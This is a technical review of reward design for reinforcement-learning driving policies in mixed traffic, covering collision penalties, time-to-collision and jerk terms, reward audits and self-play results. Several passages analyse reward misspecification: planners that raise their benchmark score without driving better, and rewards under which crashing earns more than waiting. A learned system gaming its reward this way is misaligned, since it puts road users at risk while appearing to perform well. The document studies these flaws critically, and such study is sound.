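# Reward design for safe cooperative driving in mixed traffic: collisions, time-to-collision and jerk as training signals

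## Mixed traffic and how a driving policy learns from rewards

Mixed traffic is traffic in which automated and human-driven vehicles share lanes. A connected automated vehicle (CAV) drives itself and exchanges data with other vehicles or roadside equipment. The CAVs' software cannot control the human-driven vehicles (HDVs). The penetration rate is the share of CAVs in the traffic, so six CAVs among twenty vehicles make a rate of 30%. In cooperative driving, CAVs use their data links to coordinate, for instance by opening a gap for one another. Many researchers now produce the driving rules for this by reinforcement learning, in which a program controls the CAVs in simulated traffic, receives a numerical score for what happens, and changes its behaviour to raise the score. The designer decides how to calculate the score, and this strongly affects what the vehicles learn.

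Most of the work concerns a few situations. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, lists highway merging, crossing intersections without traffic lights, and platooning. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), also a survey, finds the evidence clustered around much the same scenarios. In a ramp merge, a vehicle has to enter the main road before its lane runs out and depends on the vehicles already there to leave room. At an intersection without signals, vehicles from different arms have to settle who goes first. A platoon is a line of vehicles driving close together, which reduces air drag and fits more traffic onto the road. HDVs complicate all of these because they may close a gap that the CAVs have just agreed to open. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Control of CAV Platoon Joining Maneuvers in Mixed Traffic* (2026) studies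 one such case, a CAV joining a platoon with human drivers around it.

### Reinforcement learning

At each time step the learner, called the agent, receives an observation and chooses an action. The simulator then moves the traffic forward and returns the next observation and a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and is now usually a neural network.

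For driving, the observation is often a short list of numbers. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reviews about 100 studies that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. In these studies, the list typically included the vehicle's own position, heading and speed, and the distances and relative speeds of its neighbours. Its length ranged from about four numbers in the simplest studies to more than twenty. The action is commonly a steering command and a throttle or brake command, each often on a scale from −1 to 1.

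A policy that chased only the next reward would drive badly, since the results of braking or pulling out arrive seconds later. Training therefore maximises the return, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview, gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains by finishing sooner. The overview also estimates the horizon as roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, the horizon is about 2 seconds for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 10 seconds for $\gamma = 0.99$.

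With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 50 for a crash five seconds (50 steps) ahead weighs about 30 in the present decision. With $\gamma = 0.95$ it weighs less than 4, so a policy trained that way has little reason to start braking early.

An episode is one run of the task, for example one merge. It ends when the vehicle reaches a terminal state, such as arrival or a crash, after which it receives no more rewards. A vehicle that crashes therefore receives the collision penalty and also loses the rewards from the remaining steps. If those steps would have brought mostly penalties, ending early is an advantage, which is one reason the size of the collision penalty needs care.

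How does the policy improve? A common arrangement trains two networks. The critic estimates the return that the agent can expect from a given situation, and the actor is the policy itself. After each step, training compares what happened with the estimate:

$$A_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here $V$ is the critic's estimate and $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$. Suppose the critic's estimate for the current situation is 10. The vehicle brakes, receives a reward of 1, and reaches a situation with an estimate of 12. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the difference is $1 + 11.88 - 10 = 2.88$, which is positive, so the update makes braking more likely in similar situations. The vehicle is never told which action was right and learns only from the rewards, over a very large number of such steps.

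### Several vehicles learning at once

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several vehicles learn at the same time and affect each other's results. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes the cooperative case, in which each agent acts on its local observations and the whole team receives a joint reward. HDVs are not normally part of the team. In *CARGO* (2026), a study of ramp merging, only the CAVs learn, and the HDVs are part of the environment, where the simulator moves them using a driver model.

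One policy could command all the CAVs as if they were a single agent. Amato objects that this scales poorly, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Six CAVs with five possible actions each already have $5^6 = 15{,}625$ joint actions. The vehicles would also need a fast and reliable link at every moment. Alternatively, each vehicle can learn alone, which is simple but gives up any shared information. The most common compromise is to use joint information only during training. In the simulator, a central critic may receive the positions and actions of all the vehicles, and its estimates guide the update of each vehicle's policy. On the road, each vehicle acts on its own observations without the critic.

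### Collisions, time-to-collision and jerk

Most driving rewards draw on a few physical quantities, and the details of their definitions affect the results.

A collision is an overlap of two vehicles' footprints, which simulators usually simplify to rectangles. For two vehicles pointing the same way, with lengths $L$ and widths $W$, the rectangles overlap when

$$|\Delta x| < \frac{L_1 + L_2}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad |\Delta y| < \frac{W_1 + W_2}{2}$$

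where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the lengthwise and sideways distances between their centres. Two cars 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, with centres 4.2 m apart lengthwise and 1.5 m sideways, have collided. At 2 m sideways they are merely side by side.

Studies also count collisions differently. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated traffic, counts repeated contact between the same pair once, and only when the other vehicle is at fault. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) counts every contact that CARLA's collision sensor registers and divides by the kilometres driven. Many other studies report the share of episodes that contain a collision. All of these measures can be called "crash rate", but their values are not comparable.

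Time-to-collision (TTC) is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their present speed and course. The measure goes back to Hayward in 1972, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), and is still the most used of its kind. For one vehicle following another it is the gap divided by the closing speed:

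$$\text{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{\text{rear}} - v_{\text{front}}}$$

A car at 12 m/s that is 20 m behind a car at 4 m/s closes at 8 m/s, so its time-to-collision (TTC) is 2.5 seconds. If the rear car is no faster than the front one, the TTC is infinite. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, considers TTC informative for car-following and much less valid at intersections. "Minimum TTC" needs a definition wherever it appears, since it can mean the lowest value during an episode or the lowest across all neighbours at one moment.

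Time headway is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed. Two cars driving at 20 m/s with 20 m between them have an infinite TTC and a headway of one second. No collision is imminent, but the rear driver has one second to respond if the car in front brakes. Several countries base recommendations and fines on headway.

Jerk is the rate of change of acceleration. Passengers feel it as abruptness, and designers use it as a measure of discomfort. *Implicit Action Chunking for Smooth Continuous Control* (2026) computes it from recorded speeds by taking differences twice:

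$$a_t = \frac{v_t - v_{t-1}}{\Delta t}, \qquad j_t = \frac{a_t - a_{t-1}}{\Delta t}$$

A car that goes from steady driving to braking at 3 m/s² within half a second has a jerk of −6 m/s³. Its magnitude exceeds the limit of 4.13 m/s³ for jerk in the direction of travel set by NAVSIM, a benchmark for driving planners, whose scoring rules appear in *iPad* (2025). The time step $\Delta t$ is easy to get wrong. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that another benchmark, Bench2Drive, computes derivatives as if the simulator recorded at 10 Hz, when it records at 20 Hz. Each derivative then comes out at half its true size, which makes rides look smoother than they were.

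### A complete reward, term by term

*How Roadside Units Enhance Intersection Safety?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for intersections whose reward penalises collisions, low TTC and, instead of jerk, abrupt changes in the control commands. A roadside unit, a computer with its own laser scanner, combines its scans with data from the CAVs and computes steering and speed commands for every CAV within range. Control is therefore centralised on the road as well as in training, unlike in the common compromise that Amato describes. The policy was trained first on recorded traffic from real intersections and then in CARLA.

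The reward at each step is the sum of five terms.

| Term | Amount at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Success | $+\alpha_{\text{succ}}$ when all CAVs have reached their destinations | 100 |
| Progress | $\alpha_p$ times the distance that the CAVs advance along their routes, added up | 0.5 |
| Time-to-collision | $-\alpha_s \exp(-\text{TTC}/\beta)$ for each pair of nearby vehicles | 2.0, with $\beta = 3.0$ |
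| Collision | $-\alpha_c$ if a collision occurs | 50 |
| Smoothness | $-\alpha_{\text{sm}}$ times the squared change in each CAV's command since the last step | 0.1 |

The CAVs receive the success term only as a group, so if five cross and the sixth does not, none of them gets it. The reward also comes late. Yu and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, so with 100 steps still to go, the 100 points count as about 37. The progress term, at half a point per metre, rewards the policy for moving forward at every step, long before it has managed a complete crossing.

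The TTC term has the opposite effect. For the car at 12 m/s behind the car at 4 m/s, with a TTC of 2.5 seconds, the penalty is $2 \times e^{-2.5/3} \approx 0.87$ per step. It would be 2 at the point of contact and 0.07 at a TTC of ten seconds. If both cars are CAVs and a step lasts 0.1 seconds, they advance a combined 1.6 m and earn 0.8, which almost cancels the penalty. If the step lasted 0.05 seconds, the progress reward would halve while the TTC penalty stayed the same, so the same weights would produce a more cautious policy. The weights are therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the time step. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten publications on reinforcement learning for driving and found that only one thoroughly described its reward, discount factor, termination conditions and time step.

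Yu and colleagues also compute TTC in their own way, dividing the distance between two vehicles by the absolute difference in their velocities. A pair drawing apart therefore receives the same penalty as a pair closing in at the same rate.

A collision subtracts 50 points once, and the vehicle may also lose the success bonus. The smoothness term is small by comparison. If commands run from −1 to 1, a jump from full throttle to full brake subtracts 0.4, less than half the penalty for one step at a TTC of 2.5 seconds, so the term hardly discourages an emergency stop. It penalises changes in the command, which are related to jerk but differ from it because the vehicle's controls and mass affect how it responds. For a planner called Qwen-Drive, *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that peak braking averaged 1.88 m/s² in the planned motion but 0.53 m/s² in the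 simulated car's motion. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) accordingly sets its comfort limits on the vehicle's actual motion.

Yu and colleagues set the five weights by tuning them over repeated training runs, putting collision avoidance first, then task completion, then efficiency. This is the normal procedure. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reports that all eight publications whose authors replied to questions about the process had arrived at their rewards by trial and error. Yu and colleagues found that training slowed down whenever they removed the pre-training or parts of the network, but they did not remove any of the reward terms. Their results therefore apply to the system as a whole and do not show what the TTC term contributed, or whether the smoothness term had any effect.

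Yu and colleagues mostly evaluated the system on measures other than the reward. They rebuilt three Japanese intersections in CARLA, each with 6 CAVs and 14 HDVs, and recorded 2,000 CAV passages. They measured average travel time, the number of conflicts per passage, and the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC), which is the braking a following vehicle would need to avoid hitting the one ahead. At constant speeds, DRAC is the squared closing speed divided by twice the gap, so the pair above would need $8^2 / (2 \times 20) = 1.6$ m/s². The learned system had lower values on all three measures than Autoware, an open-source driving system that runs separately in each vehicle, and CARLA's built-in rule-based driver. Neither baseline coordinates vehicles, so the results are at least as much evidence for coordination in general as for this particular reward. Yu and colleagues treat DRAC as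 a measure of comfort, although it describes how hard a vehicle would have to brake, not how hard it did.

They also ran a trial on a university campus with one real vehicle and one simulated vehicle. The real vehicle stopped 8.5 m from a pedestrian on average, compared with 3.2 m when it planned on its own, and it passed the intersection in 12.1 seconds instead of 15.2.

### Rewarded and measured

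The same quantity often appears in both the training reward and the evaluation. In *Driving Beyond Privilege*, the success rate uses the same condition as the success reward in training. That is reasonable for a goal such as arriving without a crash, which is desirable in itself. It is riskier for a stand-in like TTC or a comfort limit, because the policy may learn to improve its score on the measure without driving better.

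Zhu and colleagues show how this happens in planners that each drive a single vehicle. Plan-R1 was trained first on recorded driving and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward adapted from the nuPlan benchmark's score. After the second stage, its score rose by 0.034 in traffic that replayed recordings and by 0.067 in traffic that reacted to it. Its average peak jerk also rose, by 0.068 and 0.145 m/s³. These increases in jerk are small, but the score barely reflected them because its comfort part only checks whether the ride stays within fixed limits. NAVSIM's original score had a more basic flaw, as it hardly accounted for driving against traffic. Zhu and colleagues built pairs of trajectories that matched in the other scored respects, but one of each pair ran an average of 8.8 m against the direction of traffic. The average scores differed by 0.00002.

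Yu and colleagues report that after the first stage of training, their policy reached about 112% of the expert level in normalised reward. Because the policy was trained on this reward, it can score higher than human drivers without being safer. The conflict counts from the 2,000 passages are better evidence of safety because the reward does not include them directly, though conflicts presumably resemble the low-TTC situations that the training penalised.

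## The collision penalty

Yu and colleagues subtract 50 points when a collision occurs. A single deduction at the moment of impact is the simplest safety signal a designer can write, and Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, cite a dozen papers that use it:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -w & \text{if the vehicle collides at step } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

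Their objection is that the formula ignores severity. A scrape at walking pace costs as much as hitting a pedestrian at full speed.

### Variants

Some designers vary the collision penalty by what the vehicle hits. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and adds 25 for arriving. The penalty for leaving the road is also 15, so when a policy must either hit a cyclist or leave the road, these penalties give it no reason to leave the road.

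Other penalties depend on the speed at impact. LeTS-Drive, a 2019 system for driving through crowds, subtracts $1000(v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the vehicle's speed in m/s. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) subtracts $C(1 + 0.1v)$, so the penalty for an impact at 10 m/s is twice the penalty at a standstill. Both formulas use the vehicle's own speed, so touching a car that is moving almost as fast is penalized as heavily as running into a parked one. The reward published with CARLA in 2017 used the damage that the simulator computes. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that this damage is extremely hard to calculate for real crashes.

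Designers also differ on what happens after a collision. The episode may end, or it may continue, so that a vehicle can crash and still arrive. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a vehicle that crashes stops immediately and becomes an obstacle for the others. A designer can instead leave out the penalty and remove the vehicle, which then loses only its chance of the arrival bonus. Delavari and colleagues list another option, a small bonus for every step without a collision, though a parked car would receive it too.

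### Why it teaches slowly

The collision penalty can come long after the actions that caused the crash. At ten steps per second and a discount factor of 0.99, a crash ten seconds away contributes only about 37% of its penalty to the return. The learning algorithm also has to work out which of the previous hundred actions caused the crash.

Collisions also become rarer as the policy improves. In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) worked out how this affects training. Suppose ordinary trips earn between −1 and 1 and an accident happens with probability $p$. Accidents change the average return by $p$ times the penalty, so the penalty must be much larger than $1/p$ to outweigh the ordinary rewards. The variance of the return then grows with $p$ times the square of the penalty, which is also much larger than $1/p$, and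 policy updates become very noisy.

If one overtaking manoeuvre in 10,000 ends in an accident and the penalty is 10,000, accidents lower the average return by 1, but the standard deviation is about 100. Measuring the average to within 0.1 takes about a million manoeuvres, of which only about 100 contain an accident. Raising the penalty to 100,000 would not help, because the noise would grow in the same proportion as the signal. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that safety should not depend on the learned part of the system at all, and enforced it with fixed constraints on the planned path.

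Fast simulators have since weakened the argument because they can generate accidents quickly. Sisask and colleagues trained one of their two policies on 57 years of simulated driving in eight to ten days, using a single graphics processor.

More data does not help with near misses, however. Passing a cyclist at one centimetre earns zero, the same as passing at one metre, so the penalty does not reward leaving more room than the policy needs to avoid contact. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) tested this outside driving, on a task of steering past pillars. Raising the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and then to 10, with ten training runs at each value, changed the clearance only partially and unreliably. Adding a reward term based on distance to the pillars produced a margin in every run. The study tried no penalty above 10, so a larger one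 might have done better.

### How large should it be?

The size of the penalty matters only in relation to the other rewards. Let a successful trip be worth 1, a crash cost $w$, and staying parked be worth 0. If a crash ends the episode and happens with probability $p$, driving has a higher expected return than parking when

$$(1-p) \cdot 1 - p \cdot w > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \frac{1}{1+w}$$

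With $w = 1$, driving has a higher expected reward than not driving as long as fewer than half of the trips end in a crash. The limit falls to 9% with $w = 10$ and to 1% with $w = 99$.

If the episode continues after the crash, the vehicle can collect both the penalty and the success reward. A trip with exactly one crash then earns $1 - w$, which is better than parking whenever $w$ is below 1.

Human crash rates give an idea of how large $w$ would need to be. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites one police-reported crash per 800,000 km in the United States and one crash per 24,800 km on the harder streets of San Francisco. If trips are 1 km long and a crash ends the episode, $w$ must be about 24,800 for parking to score higher than a driver who crashes more often than the San Francisco rate, and about 800,000 for the national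 rate. Published penalties are far smaller. Even the unusually large penalty of 10,000 in the platoon-joining study mentioned earlier is too small unless its other rewards are small.

There is also a theoretical answer, for a stricter goal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) asks how large the penalty must be for the best policy never to choose an unsafe action. It treats a crash as a trap that costs $C$ at every step for ever after. Suppose that an unsafe action leads to the trap within $H$ steps, and that ordinary rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$. At best, the unsafe choice earns $r_{\max}$ for $H$ steps before the trap closes. At worst, the safe choice earns $r_{\min}$ for ever. The safe choice always wins if

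$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a crash that unfolds over three seconds (30 steps), $C$ has to exceed 0.35 per step, which is equivalent to a single penalty of about 35. This is far smaller than the figures above because the proof assumes that every action has one certain result and that a safe vehicle can always stay safe. Neither assumption holds around human drivers, who can pull out without warning. When some risk is unavoidable, the designer must again decide how much risk to accept for a trip.

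In *ROSARL* (2023), which allows for random outcomes, the learner estimates a sufficient penalty during training and applies it whenever it reaches an unsafe state. One of the test environments, a small grid with lava where a quarter of the moves are replaced by random ones, is very different from a motorway merge.

### Rare crashes under a lenient reward

Cornelisse and colleagues gave each vehicle a reward of 1.0 for reaching its goal and penalties of 0.75 for colliding and 0.75 for running off the road. The episode continued after a collision or a road departure. The policy learned by self-play, driving many vehicles in the same scene and so practising against copies of itself. The nine-second scenes came from recorded traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, and each vehicle's goal was the point where the recorded vehicle had ended up.

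By the calculation above, a trip with one crash is worth 0.25, which is better than standing still. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a vehicle that arrives more than about three seconds after crashing has a negative return, because the goal reward is discounted more than the penalty. The reward is still very lenient toward crashes, so one might expect the learned policy to force its way through traffic.

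The trained policy crashes much less than its reward would permit. On 10,000 scenes that it had not trained on, 99.81% of vehicles reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Many vehicles in those scenes start next to their goals and hardly need to move. Without them the collision rate is 0.5%, or one crash per 200 vehicles. Each vehicle drives for nine seconds, so that is one crash in 30 minutes of driving, which is also how Cornelisse and colleagues summarise it. At an average of 40 km/h, the policy would crash every 20 km, more than a thousand times as often as in the San Francisco figure, so it is still far from safe.

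This is because $1/(1+w)$ only compares driving with parking, while training also compares different ways of driving. A clean trip earns 1 and a trip with a crash earns 0.25, so the policy gains by avoiding a crash whenever doing so loses little other reward. Even a penalty of zero can work if a crash removes the vehicle, because the crash prevents arrival and the best policy is then the one most likely to arrive.

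The size of the collision penalty matters when caution delays the vehicle. A one-second delay reduces the discounted goal reward by almost 10%. With a penalty of 0.75, waiting a second at a junction is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a crash enough to make up for the delay. The required reduction can be as high as 13 percentage points, depending on how soon after the possible crash the vehicle would arrive, and many sensible precautions achieve less. Cornelisse and colleagues found the highest collision rates at intersections, on fast highways and in crowded scenes, where one vehicle has to let another go first. They also found that vehicles with distant goals squeezed through gaps to arrive within the time limit.

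Sisask and colleagues provide more direct evidence about the weight, because they varied it within a single training run. Each vehicle drew its own collision weight $C$ between 0 and 1, and the policy received the value as an input. Vehicles had up to eight waypoints each and earned 0.25 for every one they reached. Pairs in which both vehicles had a weight below 0.1 made up 1% of all pairs but 8% of collisions. At least one vehicle had such a low weight in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of pairs would include one by chance. The other vehicle's weight made little difference, perhaps because a careful driver can only partly compensate for a careless one. The effect on running off the road levelled off at a weight of 0.25, above which vehicles hit the road edge equally often. Very small penalties therefore do harm, but raising the penalty beyond a modest size may bring no further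 benefit. The comparison is imperfect because a crash also ended the vehicle's episode when its weight was 0.5 or more.

Self-play also gives lower crash rates than mixed traffic would, because every other driver has learned the same habits. In mixed traffic, a policy that relies on others to give way will meet drivers who do not. Gigaflow, the system that Sisask and colleagues set out to reproduce, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents among copies of itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained planners by self-play with a simple reward (goal, collision and off-road terms) and with a complex one that added comfort and lane-keeping. Both kinds of planner had few at-fault collisions in self-play but did badly among vehicles that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver follows the car ahead.

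### The audit by Knox and colleagues

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, by Bradley Knox and four co-authors (2021; journal version 2023), proposes eight sanity checks for a reward function. Five identify flaws: rewarding a means instead of the outcome, ranking trips differently from people, tolerating too much risk, leaving loopholes, and omitting something that matters. The other three are warnings about counting the same thing twice, tuning by trial and error, and describing the problem incompletely.

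Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers, including all those they found on reinforcement learning for driving at leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study and asked the authors for missing details. Thirteen of the 19 rewarded a means to good driving, such as staying near the lane centre. All ten rewards they studied closely left out at least one thing they considered necessary.

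The risk check uses the returns of three hypothetical trips. In the first, the car drives well but crashes halfway. In the second, it stays parked, and in the third, it reaches its destination. These returns could be calculated for nine of the ten reward functions. In the tenth paper's task, a collision appeared to be impossible.

Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return than staying parked. For example, CARLA's 2017 reward gives 1 point per metre of progress. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for damage. Its total is about 501, against 0 for the parked car. Knox and colleagues ignored discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Discounting doesn't change the ranking here. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a speed of 60 km/h, the car still gets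 about 158 points for distance before the crash.

The remaining two rewards ranked the trips correctly. For these, Knox and colleagues calculated the indifference point, the share of successful trips at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p_s\, G_{\text{success}} + (1 - p_s)\, G_{\text{crash}}$$

Isele and colleagues' 2018 reward for crossing intersections gives 1 for success and −10 for a collision, and subtracts 0.01 at every step. The return is 0.8 for a successful crossing, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for standing still until time runs out. Driving therefore has a higher expected return than waiting if the probability of success is above $9.1/10.9 \approx 0.83$, which allows up to 17% of trips to end in a crash. Without the step penalty the limit would be 9%, so the step penalty nearly doubles the acceptable crash risk. On a route of about 20 m,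 the 17% limit corresponds to one collision every 0.11 km.

LeTS-Drive was the strictest. Its returns are about −31 for success, −120 for standing still and −2,342 for a crash, which gives an indifference point of 0.96 and 1.02 km per collision. (The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but the reward formula and the final result both correspond to −2,342.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the rate for that age group by 37. None of the nine rewards requires a policy to drive more safely than this to score higher than a parked car. Even under LeTS-Drive's reward, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often would outscore a parked car. One of the nine rewards came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply. The exact distances also depend on assumed route lengths and speeds, though a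 2,000-fold gap leaves plenty of room for error in those assumptions.

The audit evaluates rewards, not the policies trained on them. The self-play results show that a policy can be much safer than its reward requires.

### Later rewards and later checks

The calculation is easy to repeat with more recent weights. The table counts only the success and collision terms and assumes that a crash ends the episode.

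| Reward | Success | Collision | Driving pays if fewer trips crash than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isele and colleagues (2018) | 1 | −10 | 9% |
| *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) | 100 | −50 | 67% |
| *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*, vehicle hit | 25 | −10 | 71% |
| The same, pedestrian or cyclist hit | 25 | −15 | 63% |
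| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 | −0.75 | 57% (the actual episodes continue) |
| *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) | 1 | −1 | 50% |
| Yu and colleagues (2026) | 100 | −50 | 67% |

The newer rewards are more lenient than the one from 2018, and most of them add terms for speed or progress that further increase the return from moving. Some of these choices may be deliberate. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* penalizes small distances only in a baseline, and presumably relies on its risk-aware method otherwise.

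Later audits are scarce. Abouelazm and colleagues searched for a framework for validating driving rewards and found only the manual checks of Knox and colleagues, which they consider impractical for complex driving. They suggest programs that automatically generate dangerous scenarios as a starting point. They also point out that a car stuck behind a fixed obstacle can get a higher reward by crashing than by waiting. For example, one of the audited rewards, designed for urban driving in 2019, subtracts 1 point per second and 10 for a collision, so waiting longer than about ten seconds would lose more points than crashing.

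*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates part of checking a reward for faults. It represents the reward as an automaton, a diagram of states and permitted transitions, and combines it with a model of the vehicle. The program UPPAAL then searches all possible sequences of states for violations of a rule, such as that no reward may increase once the situation has become unsafe. Another rule is that gains elsewhere must not compensate for lost safety reward, the fault that Knox and colleagues found in seven of nine cases. If a rule is violated, the designer receives a counterexample before training begins. The result holds only for the modelled vehicle and obstacles, so it does not cover a human driver who behaves unexpectedly.

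### The car that refuses to move

The usual objection to a very large collision penalty is that the policy would learn to stay parked. Cornelisse and colleagues describe how this happens. At the start of training, the vehicles act at random and hit something far more often than they reach a goal. The critic learns to predict bad results from almost everything, and the updates make the actions that led to those results, such as accelerating, less likely. Eventually the vehicles stop moving. The researchers' remedy is enough random exploration early on for the vehicles to reach some goals by accident.

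*Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reports the same tendency in a simulated driver model, where the vehicle that should have yielded receives a large penalty for a collision. The policy would otherwise brake to a standstill, so the designers added a minimum speed, chosen so that the vehicle could still avoid a collision with gentle braking of 1 m/s². The policy then accelerates when the road is free and is not penalized for slowing for a stop line or a car ahead.

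Knox and colleagues accept that freezing can happen but reject the conclusion that penalties should stay small. One solution is to begin with a policy that already drives reasonably well. The other is to start with a low collision weight and raise it gradually to its true value as the policy improves. The inequality above shows why the timing matters. A policy that crashes with probability $p$ still gains by driving only while

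$$w < \frac{1-p}{p}$$

A beginner policy that crashes on 60% of its trips freezes at any weight above 0.67. This limit rises to 9 at a crash rate of 10% and to 99 at 1%. A weight of 0.75 is therefore about right for a policy that crashes on more than half of its trips, but much too low for one that crashes on one in 200. Because the low weight is temporary, the final policy trains on the reward the designer wants. Knox and colleagues propose this schedule but do not test it.

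*CORAL* (2026), a system for urban driving with a laser scanner, changes its reward weights over successive training stages. It adds a penalty for running a red light in the second stage and gradually increases it. The arrival bonus is proportional to route length, except on the shortest routes, and also rises by 40% of its base value per stage. Scaling with length is sensible, because a longer trip brings more chances to crash. But unless the crash penalty rises at least as fast, the increase per stage works against safety, because the bonus offsets more crashes per kilometre at the end of training than at the beginning. This is the reverse of what Knox and colleagues recommend.

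## The time-to-collision penalty

A penalty on low TTC gives feedback on near misses, which a collision penalty does not. Suppose a car is 40 m behind a slower one and closing at a steady 8 m/s, so its TTC is 5 seconds. With a threshold of 4 seconds and ten steps per second, it receives a penalty at each of the last 39 steps before the crash. If it brakes late but avoids the crash, it still receives some of these penalties. The learning algorithm therefore continues to get feedback from close approaches late in training, when crashes have become rare. Abouelazm and colleagues recommend combining a dense term such as TTC or headway with a one-off penalty for the collision itself.

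### Near misses in place of crashes

Road engineers had the same problem long before reinforcement learning. *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008), a US Federal Highway Administration report, shows that an intersection with four crashes a year needs 25 years to accumulate 100, roughly the number required to estimate its crash rate to within 20%. By then the traffic has changed. In the late 1960s, researchers at General Motors began to count traffic conflicts instead, which are situations where two road users will collide unless at least one of them changes speed or direction. Observers identified conflicts by looking for hard braking and swerving. Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed the time left until the collision as an objective measure of a conflict's danger.

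The method rests on a simple relation, which Davis, Hourdos and Xiong, in *Outline of a Causal Theory of Traffic Conflicts and Collisions*, trace to Hauer (1982):

$$\text{expected crashes} = \text{conflicts} \times \text{crashes per conflict}$$

Counting conflicts helps only if the ratio of crashes to conflicts is stable, and that ratio varies enormously with how a conflict is defined. An early Swedish study found about one crash per 100,000 conflicts, while FHWA found about one per 20,000 in simulated traffic. The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, which recorded ordinary American drivers for two years, logged 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes, or one crash for every 11 near-crashes.

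Attempts to relate conflicts directly to crashes have given mixed results. Davis and colleagues cite studies from the 1980s in which crashes rose with conflicts at some sites, fell at others, and elsewhere showed no relation. In a larger test, summarized in FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model (SSAM)* (2009), researchers rebuilt 83 urban intersections in a traffic simulator, counted the conflicts (low-TTC events) and compared them with insurance claims. Conflicts explained 41% of the variation in crashes, while a formula that used only average daily traffic explained 68%. The simulation was at a disadvantage because it covered only the morning peak and produced too few conflicts between vehicles on crossing paths.

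TTC does better at recognising danger within a single event. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 66 near-crashes from the 100-Car data, treating the first three seconds of each event as safe and the last three before the closest approach as dangerous. With the best threshold, 4.2 seconds, TTC detected 94% of the near-crashes with no false alarms. This slightly overstates TTC's performance, because Jiao and colleagues chose the threshold on the same events that they scored, the test included no ordinary driving apart from those opening seconds, and in 64 of the 66 events the other vehicle was directly ahead or behind. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflict prediction at signalised intersections, cites work by Amini and colleagues in which TTC became less reliable when predicting conflicts more than about two seconds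 ahead.

These findings are also hard to apply to a learned policy. Davis and colleagues show that the ratio of crashes to conflicts depends on how well drivers evade. A policy may be better or worse at evasion than the humans who produced the statistics, so halving the number of low-TTC moments need not halve the crashes.

### Where 1.5 seconds comes from

The most common threshold comes from the Swedish conflict technique, which at first defined a conflict at an urban intersection as serious if the TTC was below 1.5 seconds when a road user began evasive action. When the Swedish researchers moved on to rural intersections, they found they also had to consider speed, and they eventually graded conflicts by TTC divided by closing speed.

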